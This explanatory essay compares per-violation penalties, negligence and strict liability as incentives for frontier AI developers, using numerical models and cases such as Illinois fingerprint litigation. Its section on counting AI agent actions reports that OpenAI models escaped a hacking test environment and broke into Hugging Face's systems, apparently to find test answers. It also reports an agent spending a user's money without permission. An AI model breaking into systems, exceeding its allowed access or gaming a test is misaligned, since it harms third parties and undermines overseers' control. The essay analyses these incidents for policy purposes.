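# Per-instance penalties and harm-based liability as incentives for AI developers

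## What are per-instance penalties and harm-based liability?

Per-instance penalties and harm-based liability are two ways to make a company pay when its activities endanger other people. Under a per-instance penalty, the company owes a sum set in advance by legislators for each violation, regardless of how much harm the violation caused. Under harm-based liability, the company owes nothing until harm occurs, and the amount it owes grows with the size of the harm. A speeding ticket is a per-instance penalty, while a court order to pay for the car that the speeding driver wrecked is harm-based liability. Many industries are subject to both. Lawmakers and legal scholars now disagree about how to apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (laws define the term differently, often by the computing power used in training). The choice matters most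 for accidents that are very unlikely and very large.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm escapes through a gap in the company's containment and spreads to millions of computers. Suppose it damages 2 million computers at an average cost of $200 each, or $400 million in all. Suppose also that a statute forbids any connection between a test system and the open internet, with a penalty of $1 million per violation, and that the worm escaped through one such connection, which a flaw in a supplier's software had left open.

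Under the statute the company owes $1 million. It would owe the same if the worm had wrecked a hundred times as many machines.

Under negligence, a defendant is liable for harm only if it took less than reasonable care. If the supplier had published a fix for the flaw months earlier and the company never installed it, a court would probably find the company negligent and order it to pay compensatory damages, which equal the victims' loss, here $400 million. If nobody could have known of the flaw and the company's other precautions were sound, the company would owe nothing, and the owners of the computers would bear the loss.

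Under strict liability the company pays $400 million in either case, because a defendant must pay for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care. Under existing law, as Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, someone who blasts with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must compensate anyone injured as a result, however careful they were. For AI developers in the United States, the default is negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could conceivably apply strict liability to frontier AI development, but note that judges are reluctant to extend it to new activities.

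The ranking of these bills can reverse. If security software stops the worm after three laptops, the incident is a near miss, meaning it did limited harm but could have been a catastrophe. The statutory penalty is still $1 million, but strict liability now costs the company $600.

### Four separate choices

A payment rule has to specify what event triggers payment, how the sum is set, whether somebody must prove fault, and who collects the money. A fixed fine and strict liability are not opposites, because the first concerns how the sum is set and the second concerns whether fault must be proved. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorted legal methods in a similar way, by the type of sanction, the stage at which the law steps in, and the party who acts.

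The law can impose a sanction for an act or for a harm. An act-based sanction penalizes conduct that breaks a rule, even if no harm follows. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of a hotel without sprinklers. A city can fine the owner before any fire starts, or wait for a fire and make the owner pay for the damage. Which is better depends largely on who knows more about the danger. If officials know less than the company, waiting has an advantage, since the harm is itself evidence that the conduct was dangerous. Officials do better to step in early when they know more, for example when only the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer.

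Setting the right penalty for an act also takes more information than setting liability for the harm it causes. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, considers an act that has a 10 percent chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The right charge for the act is the expected harm of $100, whether or not the harm occurs. An official who wrongly put the probability at 1 percent would charge $10. Under harm-based liability, a court would only need to measure the $1,000 of harm after it occurred.

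The sum can be fixed, or it can be based on the harm, the offender's gain or the offender's turnover. A fixed sum is predictable and spares the court from valuing losses, but it matches the danger of a particular act only by chance. A share of turnover makes a large firm feel the penalty as much as a small one, though turnover is a poor measure of how dangerous the conduct was. Taking away the offender's gain seems fair, but it works badly because even a small underestimate leaves the act profitable. In Shavell's example, an act earns the offender $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm. If a court estimates the gain at $950 and takes that, the offender keeps $50 and has reason to go ahead. A penalty based on the harm could still deter the act even if the court made a much larger error in estimating it.

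Rules also differ in whether they require fault. Applying a fault-based rule means judging the conduct, in Shavell's terms by whether the expected harm exceeded the benefit, as when someone gains $60 by imposing an expected harm of $100. A strict rule requires no such judgment. People often confuse the question of fault with how the payment is measured, so the table puts them on separate axes and shows what the company in the worm story would owe.

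| | Fixed sum | Sum equal to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody must prove carelessness** | $1 million if the company ignored the repair; otherwise nothing | $400 million if the company ignored the repair; otherwise nothing (negligence) |
| **No proof of carelessness needed** | $1 million either way | $400 million either way (strict liability) |

The table's rows separate fault-based from strict liability, and its columns separate fixed sums from amounts that depend on harm. Lawyers usually reserve the term "strict liability" for the bottom right cell, but the bottom left cell is just as strict. A typical parking ticket belongs in the bottom left, because the officer need not show that the driver was careless and the fine is the same whether or not the car blocked an ambulance.

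The last choice is who collects the money. A company pays a civil penalty to the state for breaking a rule, and no criminal conviction is needed. Statutory damages are a per-instance sum that goes to the victim, who need not prove the size of the loss. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a 2026 Florida bill on companion chatbots that would have let minors and their guardians sue for up to $10,000 per violation. What the law counts as an instance can matter more than the sum set for each one. If the worm statute gave $1,000 to the owner of each infected computer, the company would owe $2 billion, five times the harm.

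Shavell argues for paying victims because they often know who hurt them, and a payment gives them a reason to come forward. For example, a pedestrian hit by an object falling from a crane can usually identify the construction firm. He favors public inspectors for hazards that ordinary people can't assess, such as an unsafe cooling system in a nuclear plant. An AI company's test environment looks more like the nuclear plant, since outsiders can't readily see what happens inside it.

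Victims may also collect punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation and are meant to punish or deter. US courts reserve them for outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to the rights of others. If the worm company's engineers had warned managers about the open connection and the managers had ignored them, a jury might award punitive damages. The essay *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the tight limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in current US law. However, Shavell points out that under a strict rule, a sanction greater than the harm discourages acts that do more good than damage. A fault rule avoids this problem if courts are accurate, because they never penalize those acts.

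In all these examples the developer pays. Legislators can instead make a deployer pay (a person or company that uses another's AI model), and companies can shift the cost among themselves by contract. Shifting the cost without reducing the danger is called risk-shifting.

### Expected liability, care and activity

In the standard economic account, per-instance penalties and harm-based liability influence a developer through its expected liability, which is the sum it would have to pay multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A developer that cares about profit compares this number with the cost of a precaution.

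Suppose that, before the accident, each testing program the worm company runs without the repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a worm that does $400 million of damage. The expected harm is $400,000 per program. Installing and checking repairs costs $100,000 per program and lowers the chance to 1 in 10,000, which reduces the expected harm to $40,000. The company would therefore spend $100,000 to prevent $360,000 of expected harm. If it must pay for whatever harm it does, and expects the victims to find it and win, it will buy the repair because the repair saves more in expected liability than it costs. If the victims bear the loss, the repair is only an expense to the company. This is the basic reason to think that a firm takes more care when it bears the cost of the harm.

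The effect of the statutory penalty depends on a different probability, the chance that an official notices the open connection. If inspectors find one open connection in twenty, the expected penalty is about $50,000, and leaving the connection open is cheaper than repairing it. If they find one in five, the expected penalty is $200,000, and the repair is cheaper. To make up for imperfect detection, economists calculate the fine by dividing the harm by the probability of catching the offender. In an example on the legal reference site FindLaw, a harm of $1,000 and a detection rate of 25 percent lead to a fine of $4,000. By the same calculation, the penalty for the open connection would need to be $8 million if inspectors find one in twenty.

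These predictions assume that a firm calculates well and acts in its own interest. Ramakrishnan thinks this assumption is strongest for sophisticated commercial companies, which seems right when they are compared with ordinary drivers. But in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) lists many factors that pull a company's incentives away from the efficient level of care, including races for market share, the prospect of a government bailout and overconfidence. He finds several of them in the frontier AI industry.

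The company decides how many testing programs to run as well as how carefully to run each one. Economists call the amount of a risky activity someone does the activity level, and they distinguish it from the level of care. For a driver, the activity level is the number of miles driven, and care is the caution taken per mile.

The distinction matters because negligence and strict liability can lead people to take the same care but engage in different amounts of a risky activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, illustrates this with drivers and pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who always takes due care never pays for accidents, even though careful driving still kills some pedestrians, so he considers only his own enjoyment when deciding how much to drive. Under strict liability, he pays for those accidents, so he drives only when the trip is worth more to him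 than the expected damage. Businesses pass on the same incentives through prices. A taxi firm under negligence leaves the cost of the remaining accidents out of its fares, so passengers take too many rides.

The worm company faces the same decision. Even after the repair, each program imposes $40,000 of expected harm on strangers, so a program that would earn $30,000 after all other costs would leave society worse off. The company drops such a program under strict liability but runs it under negligence, since a court applying the negligence rule would find its care adequate.

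The line between care and activity is less clear for AI than for driving. Weil argues for strict liability partly on the ground that a negligence court looks only at precautions and cannot consider whether someone should have engaged in a dangerous activity at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model with known residual dangers can be described as either too much activity or too little care, and that courts already treat some decisions to sell as careless in themselves. For example, a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This reply is persuasive for a single reckless release, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about activity when a hundred releases each look reasonable and their small residual risks add up.

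### Why rare catastrophes are a hard case

In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental AI agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission (Haykel 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). Ordinary liability is well suited to harms like this because the victim noticed, he knew which company was responsible, and that company could easily repay him. Similar incidents will also happen often enough for everyone to learn from them. A rare catastrophe may have none of these features.

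Companies and courts learn slowly when accidents are rare. In the worm example, the careless company runs ten times the risk of the careful one, yet over a hundred testing programs it has about a 90 percent chance of no accident at all, compared with about 99 percent for the careful company. If both records are clean, outsiders and the companies' own managers can hardly tell which company is the careful one. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judge-made law develops only as fast as cases arrive, and that the parties settle most viable claims before judgment. They add that when nobody can measure a risk well, the companies that push ahead hardest may be those that most underestimate it. Without a track record to study, researchers turn to expert opinion. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US specialists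 which measures look most promising.

The losses can also exceed a company's assets. Shavell gives the example of a movie theater fire that kills so many people that the damages far exceed what the owner has. Such an owner is judgment-proof, meaning that their assets and insurance are too small to pay the full damages a court could award. Once damages exceed what the owner can pay, further harm doesn't increase the payment, so the threat of damages no longer grows with the danger. AI developers are much richer than theater owners, but Ramakrishnan expects that paying full compensation in some misuse scenarios would bankrupt even the wealthiest of them.

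The victims may also never sue. If an accident kills everyone or destroys the courts, no one is left to bring a claim or hear it. Lawsuits can also fail after much smaller disasters. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if a criminal steals someone's bank login with an AI system's help, the victim may never find out that AI was involved, and losses spread thinly over many people and jurisdictions are hard to litigate. Election interference may cause no injury that a court knows how to value in money.

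Market pressure reinforces liability in other cases but is weaker here. Customers who understand a product's risks can refuse to buy it or insist on a lower price, but the people whose computers the worm destroyed were not the company's customers and could do neither. Trout finds that markets discipline companies more for small risks and harms to their own customers than for catastrophes that fall on outsiders.

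All this favors act-based penalties, which can apply before anyone is hurt and can be far smaller than the eventual loss, so the company can usually pay them. But officials must then say in advance which acts are dangerous and how dangerous they are. Shavell observes that fire safety regulators mostly keep to things they can judge with confidence and check cheaply. For example, they require sprinklers in a hotel but don't regulate how much wood is in its basement. Suitable requirements are much harder to identify in frontier AI, where developers generally know more about their models than any regulator does.

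## How much safety would each rule buy from a developer that can pay?

Economists compare liability rules with a simple model in which a company decides how much to spend on precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm an accident would do. The expected cost to society is then

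x + p(x)h,

the price of the precautions plus the expected harm. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Care reaches its best level when one more dollar of precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

The company instead minimizes x plus its own expected liability. If that liability equals p(x)h, the company's cheapest choice is also the cheapest for society. Under other rules, the two choices can differ.

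We can compare the rules using Ramakrishnan's figures for an AI developer, which are illustrative because nobody has measured such risks. A catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, and its probability is 2 percent if the developer takes no precautions. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and lowers the probability to 1 percent, an advanced regime costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5 percent, and a comprehensive regime costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1 percent. Ramakrishnan's developer has only $5 billion in assets, which changes the results, so we assume instead that the developer can pay any judgment in full.

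The table shows the developer's expected total cost, in millions of dollars, under five rules. Bold type marks the cheapest choice in each column. The prices are totals, so the comprehensive regime costs $200 million in all. If each price were added to the lower ones instead, the developer would still make the same choice under every rule.

| Safety regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime | $1 million per catastrophe | $5,000 for each of 1 million victims | $1 billion fine for lacking the comprehensive regime, detected one time in ten |
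|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4,000 | **0.02** | 100 | **100** |
| Basic | 2,010 | 2,010 | 10.01 | **60** | 110 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 1,050 | 50.01 | 75 | 150 |
| Comprehensive | **400** | **200** | 200.00 | 205 | 200 |

### Liability for the harm

Under strict liability, the developer pays the full $200 billion if the catastrophe happens, so its total expected cost is the same as society's. It buys the comprehensive regime because the last $150 million of spending reduces its expected liability by $800 million.

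Strict liability would not always lead a developer to take the fullest precautions. If the comprehensive regime cost $900 million, the developer would choose the advanced one. That would also be better for society, since spending the extra $850 million would prevent only $800 million of expected harm.

Negligence leads to the same level of care for a different reason. If courts treat the comprehensive regime as reasonable care, a developer that does less must pay for any catastrophe, so its total cost is at least $1,050 million. A developer that buys the comprehensive regime pays $200 million for it and owes no damages, so it has no reason to spend more. Shavell credits a 1973 article by Brown with the first proof that both rules produce the best level of care.

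Under negligence, however, this result depends on the court setting the right standard. If the court mistakenly accepts the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer spends only $50 million, and its potential victims bear $1 billion of expected harm. Spending another $150 million would have prevented most of that harm.

A standard set too high can make a developer overspend only up to a point. The developer would comply with a standard costing $300 million, even if it were hardly safer than the comprehensive regime, because falling short would cost $400 million in precautions and expected liability. But it would ignore a standard costing $1 billion, go back to the comprehensive regime and pay for any harm. As Shavell pointed out in 1980, a company that chooses to be negligent because the standard is too high is in effect strictly liable.

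A negligence standard also can't cover precautions that courts can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be how seriously its engineers take an odd test result. Strict liability still gives the developer a reason to improve such conduct.

Negligence also does not solve the activity-level problem. Even with the comprehensive regime, each release of a new AI system imposes $200 million of expected harm that the developer doesn't pay for. In 1980, Shavell found that courts applying negligence should therefore usually require somewhat more care than would otherwise be best, because the added expense discourages the activity and partly offsets the tendency to do too much of it.

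### A fixed sum for each catastrophe or victim

If the law charges $1 million per catastrophe, the developer's expected liability without precautions is $20,000. Even the basic regime costs 500 times as much, so the developer buys no precautions.

The fixed sum would have to be far larger to change this, though it wouldn't have to equal the harm. The basic regime costs $10 million and reduces the risk by one percentage point, so it pays for itself once the sum exceeds $1 billion. Moving up to the advanced regime costs another $40 million and reduces the risk by a further half point, so it pays for itself once the sum exceeds $8 billion. The final step costs another $150 million and reduces the risk by 0.4 points, so the developer takes it only if a catastrophe would cost it more than $37.5 billion.

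That last threshold is less than a fifth of the harm. It is so low because Ramakrishnan's figures include only four regimes, and the best one costs little relative to the harm it prevents. If the developer could adjust its spending dollar by dollar, any charge below the harm would lead it to take somewhat less care than it should.

A fixed sum per victim comes closer to harm-based liability because the total grows with the number of people hurt. With one million victims at $5,000 each, the developer would owe $5 billion. That makes the basic regime worth buying but not the advanced one, so the developer accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, ten times the risk it would accept under strict liability. It accepts more risk because each victim loses an average of $200,000 but collects only $5,000.

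The result depends heavily on how the harm is spread. Suppose the same $200 billion in harm consists of 20,000 deaths, valued at $10 million each. At $5,000 per victim, the developer owes $100 million and buys no precautions. If instead 10 million people lose $20,000 each, the developer owes $50 billion and buys the comprehensive regime. A per-victim sum therefore gives the weakest protection where each person's loss is greatest, unless legislators set separate amounts for different injuries.

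Precautions can also make a catastrophe smaller without making it less likely. A developer might build a system that shuts down a runaway AI agent after it has damaged a thousand computers. Under strict liability, the system saves the developer money by lowering the damages it owes. A charge per victim has a similar effect, but a flat charge per catastrophe gives the developer no reason to build the system.

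### A fixed penalty for a missing precaution

A statute can instead require the comprehensive regime and fine any developer that lacks it, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The standard theory of such penalties comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Their choice depends on the benefit of the offense, the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment.

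Skipping the comprehensive regime saves a developer $200 million. A developer that cares only about average costs will therefore comply only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least that much.

The developer compares the expected penalty with the $200 million it would gain by breaking the law, regardless of the size of the catastrophe. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, a $1 billion fine amounts to an expected penalty of $100 million, so the developer breaks the law. To deter it, the fine would have to be $2 billion at that rate of detection, or $20 billion if inspectors catch one offender in a hundred.

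A regulator could tie fines to harm by setting the expected fine for each regime equal to the expected harm under it. The expected fine would then be $4 billion for a developer without precautions, $1 billion with the advanced regime, and $200 million with the comprehensive regime, which still leaves some risk. The developer's totals would equal those in the strict liability column. Garoupa and Obidzinski conclude more generally in *The Scope of Punishment* that act-based and harm-based sanctions can deter equally well if offenders are indifferent to risk.

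To do this, the regulator would have to know the probability of catastrophe under each regime. A court charging for harm would not need to know this. Charging for harm also costs less to administer, as Shavell notes, because courts get involved only after an accident. Under the comprehensive regime, that would be about once in a thousand releases. Inspectors, by contrast, would have to examine many developers whose systems never hurt anyone.

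The state can also prevent the conduct altogether, for example by refusing permission to operate a nuclear plant or by fencing a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. Shavell finds prevention attractive where sanctions work poorly, such as when offenders are hard to catch. However, a mistaken refusal stops a useful activity entirely.

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four considerations: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much administration costs. He concludes that existing law broadly follows these considerations, leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and regulating major health and environmental hazards directly. Frontier AI shares features with both groups, since developers know more about the danger,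 which favors liability, but the possible harms look more like those of a dangerous chemical, which favors regulation.

### Marginal deterrence

A single penalty for lacking the comprehensive regime can also leave a developer with no reason to take any precautions if the penalty is slightly too low. Suppose the expected fine is $180 million, and the developer still saves $20 million by breaking the law. It has no reason to keep even the basic regime, because the fine is the same for a developer with half the required precautions as for one with none. The public then faces a 2 percent risk of catastrophe.

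*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) described the same problem in criminal law. Becker's theory seems to favor very harsh punishments, since raising a fine costs the state much less than catching more offenders. Stigler objected that people choose which offense to commit as well as whether to offend. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. To discourage the worse offense, the law must punish it more heavily. Economists call the effect of this added punishment marginal deterrence.

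Legislators could apply the idea by dividing the $180 million into steps. Suppose the expected fine is $20 million for lacking the basic regime, a further $60 million for lacking the advanced one, and a further $100 million for lacking the comprehensive one. A developer with no precautions still faces an expected fine of $180 million. Its total cost is $170 million with the basic regime, $150 million with the advanced regime, and $200 million with the comprehensive regime, so it chooses the advanced regime. The risk falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent even though the largest penalty hasn't changed.

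Harm-based liability creates such steps without legislators having to define them. A developer that refused to buy the comprehensive regime would still cut its expected liability by $1 billion if it moved from the basic regime to the advanced one.

Economists disagree about how steeply fines should rise with harm, partly because they make different assumptions about enforcement. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* finds that having a choice among several offenses can justify steeper increases, because these push people who will offend anyway toward less harmful offenses. This holds if every offense is equally likely to be detected, as when one inspection covers a developer's whole safety program. If the state can adjust its enforcement effort separately for each offense, the best sanction is the same for every offense.

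Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, also assume that officials monitor all levels of an activity at the same rate, but they let the rate of prosecution vary. They conclude that for minor offenses the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. For an AI safety statute, this suggests modest fines or none for late paperwork, and much larger ones for omitting a major precaution.

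### When the assumptions fail

The developer in this example knows the probability of a catastrophe under each regime, but a real one might be far too optimistic. If it believes the risks are a tenth of their true size, it expects total costs under strict liability of $400 million with no precautions, $210 million with the basic regime, $150 million with the advanced regime and $220 million with the comprehensive one. It therefore buys the advanced regime, which leaves the risk at five times the best level. If it underestimates the risks a hundredfold, it buys only the basic regime.

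Optimism about the risks weakens negligence slightly less than strict liability, because a developer that meets the negligence standard escapes all of its remaining liability. Under negligence, a developer would still buy the comprehensive regime if it estimated the risks at 15 percent of their true size, while under strict liability its estimate would have to be almost 19 percent. Neither margin is large enough to rely on, because experts can disagree about such probabilities by a factor of ten or more.

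A penalty for a missing precaution can motivate a developer whatever it believes about the catastrophe, because it only has to believe that inspectors might notice the omission. This is an advantage over both forms of liability if regulators understand the danger better than the developer does, but if regulators are equally mistaken, they will require the wrong precautions.

The developer in the model also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million. Most people and many companies don't think this way. A developer that dreads a huge judgment might spend more on safety than the model predicts. But managers may also give too little attention to a remote threat. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. If the same is true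 of AI companies, a $2 billion fine with a 10 percent chance of detection would deter more than a $20 billion fine with a 1 percent chance. Strict liability would also deter less than the model predicts, because its whole incentive comes from a very large payment that the developer will probably never owe.

In practice a single company rarely controls every precaution. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. The supplier and its customers can all pay for additional safety training. In the main version of the model, the customers bear the cost of accidents, while the supplier benefits from safety only through the fees it can charge. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full value of its investment. Tsoy's model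 shows why it can matter who pays, even when the companies bargain with one another. Minimum safety requirements raise investment in the model, but strict ones also reduce profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model doesn't show what a frontier developer would do about them.

The assumption that courts and inspectors make no mistakes matters more for some rules than others. In this example, a court applying strict liability could overlook four-fifths of the harm and the developer would still choose the comprehensive regime, because the remaining $40 billion is above the $37.5 billion threshold. Under a negligence rule, a court's error about reasonable care changes the developer's behavior much more easily, for example if the court accepts the advanced regime as sufficient.

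Punishing the innocent by mistake also weakens deterrence, as Stigler noted, because it reduces the reward for obeying the law. Suppose inspectors fine 15 percent of the developers that lack the comprehensive regime but also, by mistake, 5 percent of those that have it. Complying then lowers the chance of a fine by only ten percentage points, so the fine must be $2 billion to make compliance worthwhile, compared with about $1.3 billion without the mistakes.

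The analysis so far has ignored what victims can do to reduce the danger. Potential victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, can install updates and keep backups. If they expect full compensation for every loss, they have little financial reason to do so. Courts can restore the incentive by refusing damages to careless victims under a defense called contributory negligence.

Shavell proved in 1980 that no liability rule based on care and harm alone can give both injurers and victims the right incentives about how much to engage in a risky activity, because each side would have to bear the entire loss. Having the injurer pay the state for the harm while the victims bear their own losses solves this problem. A civil penalty equal to the harm would do this, but it would leave the victims uncompensated.

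Finally, we have assumed that the developer expects a claim after every catastrophe. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, relaxes this assumption by adding q, the probability that victims sue. A company that can pay in full then minimizes x + p(x)qh, as if the harm were qh rather than h. With a one-in-ten chance of a lawsuit, our developer would buy only the advanced regime.

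Regulation has a different fault in Shavell's model. Officials can't tell how dangerous each company is, so they must require the same precautions from every company. Suppose a second developer faces the same prices and probabilities, but its AI system could do only $2 billion of harm. The basic regime would have the lowest total social cost for this developer, at $30 million. If officials required the comprehensive regime from everyone, the second developer would spend $200 million to prevent $38 million of expected harm.

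Suppose that victims of either developer sue successfully one time in five. Liability alone leads the larger developer to buy the comprehensive regime, but the smaller one buys nothing because its expected liability is only $8 million. The total cost to society is $440 million. Requiring both developers to buy the comprehensive regime, without liability, raises the total to $602 million. If the law instead requires only the basic regime and keeps liability, the larger developer still buys the comprehensive regime, the smaller one buys the basic regime, and the total is $430 million.

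The gain from combining the two methods disappears if lawsuits are too rare. When victims sue only one time in ten, liability no longer gives the larger developer enough reason to go beyond the advanced regime. The best policy is then to require the comprehensive regime from both companies, even though the smaller one's extra spending is wasted. Adding liability to that requirement changes neither company's behavior.

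## Do damages counted per violation lead to safer conduct or to settlements?

Laws that set damages per violation often don't make clear what counts as one violation, so courts must decide, sometimes after a company has broken the rule for years. The best-known such dispute is about fingerprints in Illinois.

### Counting fingerprint scans

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint, face scan or similar identifier. People whose data a company takes without consent can sue for $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. They can claim their actual losses instead if these are larger. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in a case against the amusement park company Six Flags, that people can sue over a violation even if they lost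 nothing.

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where employees scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She alleged that the company had collected these scans for years without valid consent. White Castle replied that it could have violated the law only once per employee, at the first scan. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a new claim arises with every scan or transmission. White Castle estimated that damages could then exceed $17 billion for up to 9,500 current and former workers, or about $1.8 million per worker, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. The court softened the result by giving trial judges discretion over the amount, as Inside Class Actions (2023) noted, but a company could not know in advance how a judge would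 use it.

Illinois changed the rule in August 2024, so a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, according to Inside Privacy. Under this rule, White Castle's 9,500 workers could collect at most $9.5 million if the company was negligent, or $47.5 million if it was reckless. The company settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker.

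Lawyers then fought over whether the amendment covered lawsuits already under way. Federal district courts had unanimously held that it did not, according to Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the federal appeals court covering Illinois reversed three of those decisions. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the damages, not the standards of liability, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*. The law firm Reed Smith puts the exposure in those cases at $1,000 per person for negligence and up to $5,000 for intentional violations. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, so they could still decide otherwise.

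Neither counting every scan nor counting only the first gives an employer quite the right incentive. The thousandth scan of the same finger adds almost nothing to the worker's risk, so damages that grow with every scan soon bear no relation to the harm. But if only the first scan counts, an employer that has already broken the law owes nothing more for continuing, so it has little financial reason to fix its consent forms for existing staff unless a court orders it to.

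### Counting the actions of AI agents

An AI agent can take thousands of actions without a person deciding on any of them, so the unit of counting matters even more. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several of its models, the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

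Citing Hugging Face's technical review, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents took 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a consistent figure of more than 17,000 recorded events, though it also mentioned "tens of thousands" of automated actions. OpenAI's statement gives no total. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, so they do not amount to 17,600 break-ins.

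A court could count several other things. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. OpenAI reported that its models also used four accounts on four other services, bringing the number of organizations whose systems or accounts they entered to five. The table applies two rates to each count: the penalty of up to $2,500 per violation that public prosecutors can seek under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the $1 million charged under the imaginary statute in the worm example.

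| What counts as one violation | Number | At $2,500 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole incident | 1 | $2,500 | $1 million |
| Each organization entered | 5 | $12,500 | $5 million |
| Each day | 6 | $15,000 | $6 million |
| Each agent | about 700 | $1.75 million | $700 million |
| Each recorded action | about 17,600 | $44 million | $17.6 billion |

These sums are hard to compare with the actual loss because Hugging Face's disclosure gives no dollar figure for it. The company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside specialists. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents did, and as of July OpenAI had agreed to neither, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing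 OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. But that was a negotiating demand, so it is weak evidence of the loss. IBM's 2025 survey of companies that had suffered data breaches offers a rough comparison, with an average cost of about $4.4 million. If the loss was near that, $1 million for the incident would cover less than a quarter of it, and $1 million per action would be about four thousand times the loss.

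The number of actions is also a poor measure of the danger. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agents only simulated the destructive commands they tried on the company's cloud systems. A simulated command would add as much to the count as a real one. A more capable model that broke in on its tenth attempt would incur a much smaller penalty than one that failed thousands of times first, although the more capable model is probably more dangerous.

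Counting actions does have one advantage. The bill grows until someone stops the agents, so the developer has a reason to watch its tests closely. Counting days would provide the same reason without making the bill depend on how many failed attempts a model makes per hour. Another option is to count the precautions the developer left out. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from high-risk hacking, and it made that choice once, or at most a few times. Counting omitted precautions would tie the bill to decisions made by people at the company, but with so few violations, each penalty would have to be very large.

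Existing hacking laws may not apply. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. That law requires intent, and no one at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Negligence is therefore a better fit, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq.

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 avoids the counting problem. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, seeks no damages and has instead asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. The complaint cites a California law that bars a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI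 calls the lawsuit "completely without merit."

OpenAI had already announced changes by then. In July it tightened controls on its research infrastructure, accepting that this would slow research, and stopped its researchers from using the unreleased model involved. No court had ordered it to pay anything. Publicity, fear of later lawsuits and the company's own alarm could each explain these steps, so they are weak evidence about the effect of any particular payment rule.

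### What companies paid and what they changed

Companies have faced very large claims over facial data and books because damages were counted per violation and the alleged violations reached the millions. Each exposure below is the statutory sum multiplied by the number of alleged violations, so it is the amount plaintiffs could threaten to seek rather than what a court was likely to award.

| Case | Exposure | Payment | Change in conduct |
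|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Illinois class action | $6.9 billion, at $1,000 for each of about 6.9 million people | $650 million | Face recognition off unless users opted in; whole system closed in 2021 |
| Clearview AI, national class action | Over $1 billion if it scanned even a tenth of Illinois residents | A 23 percent stake, valued at about $52 million | None required by this settlement |
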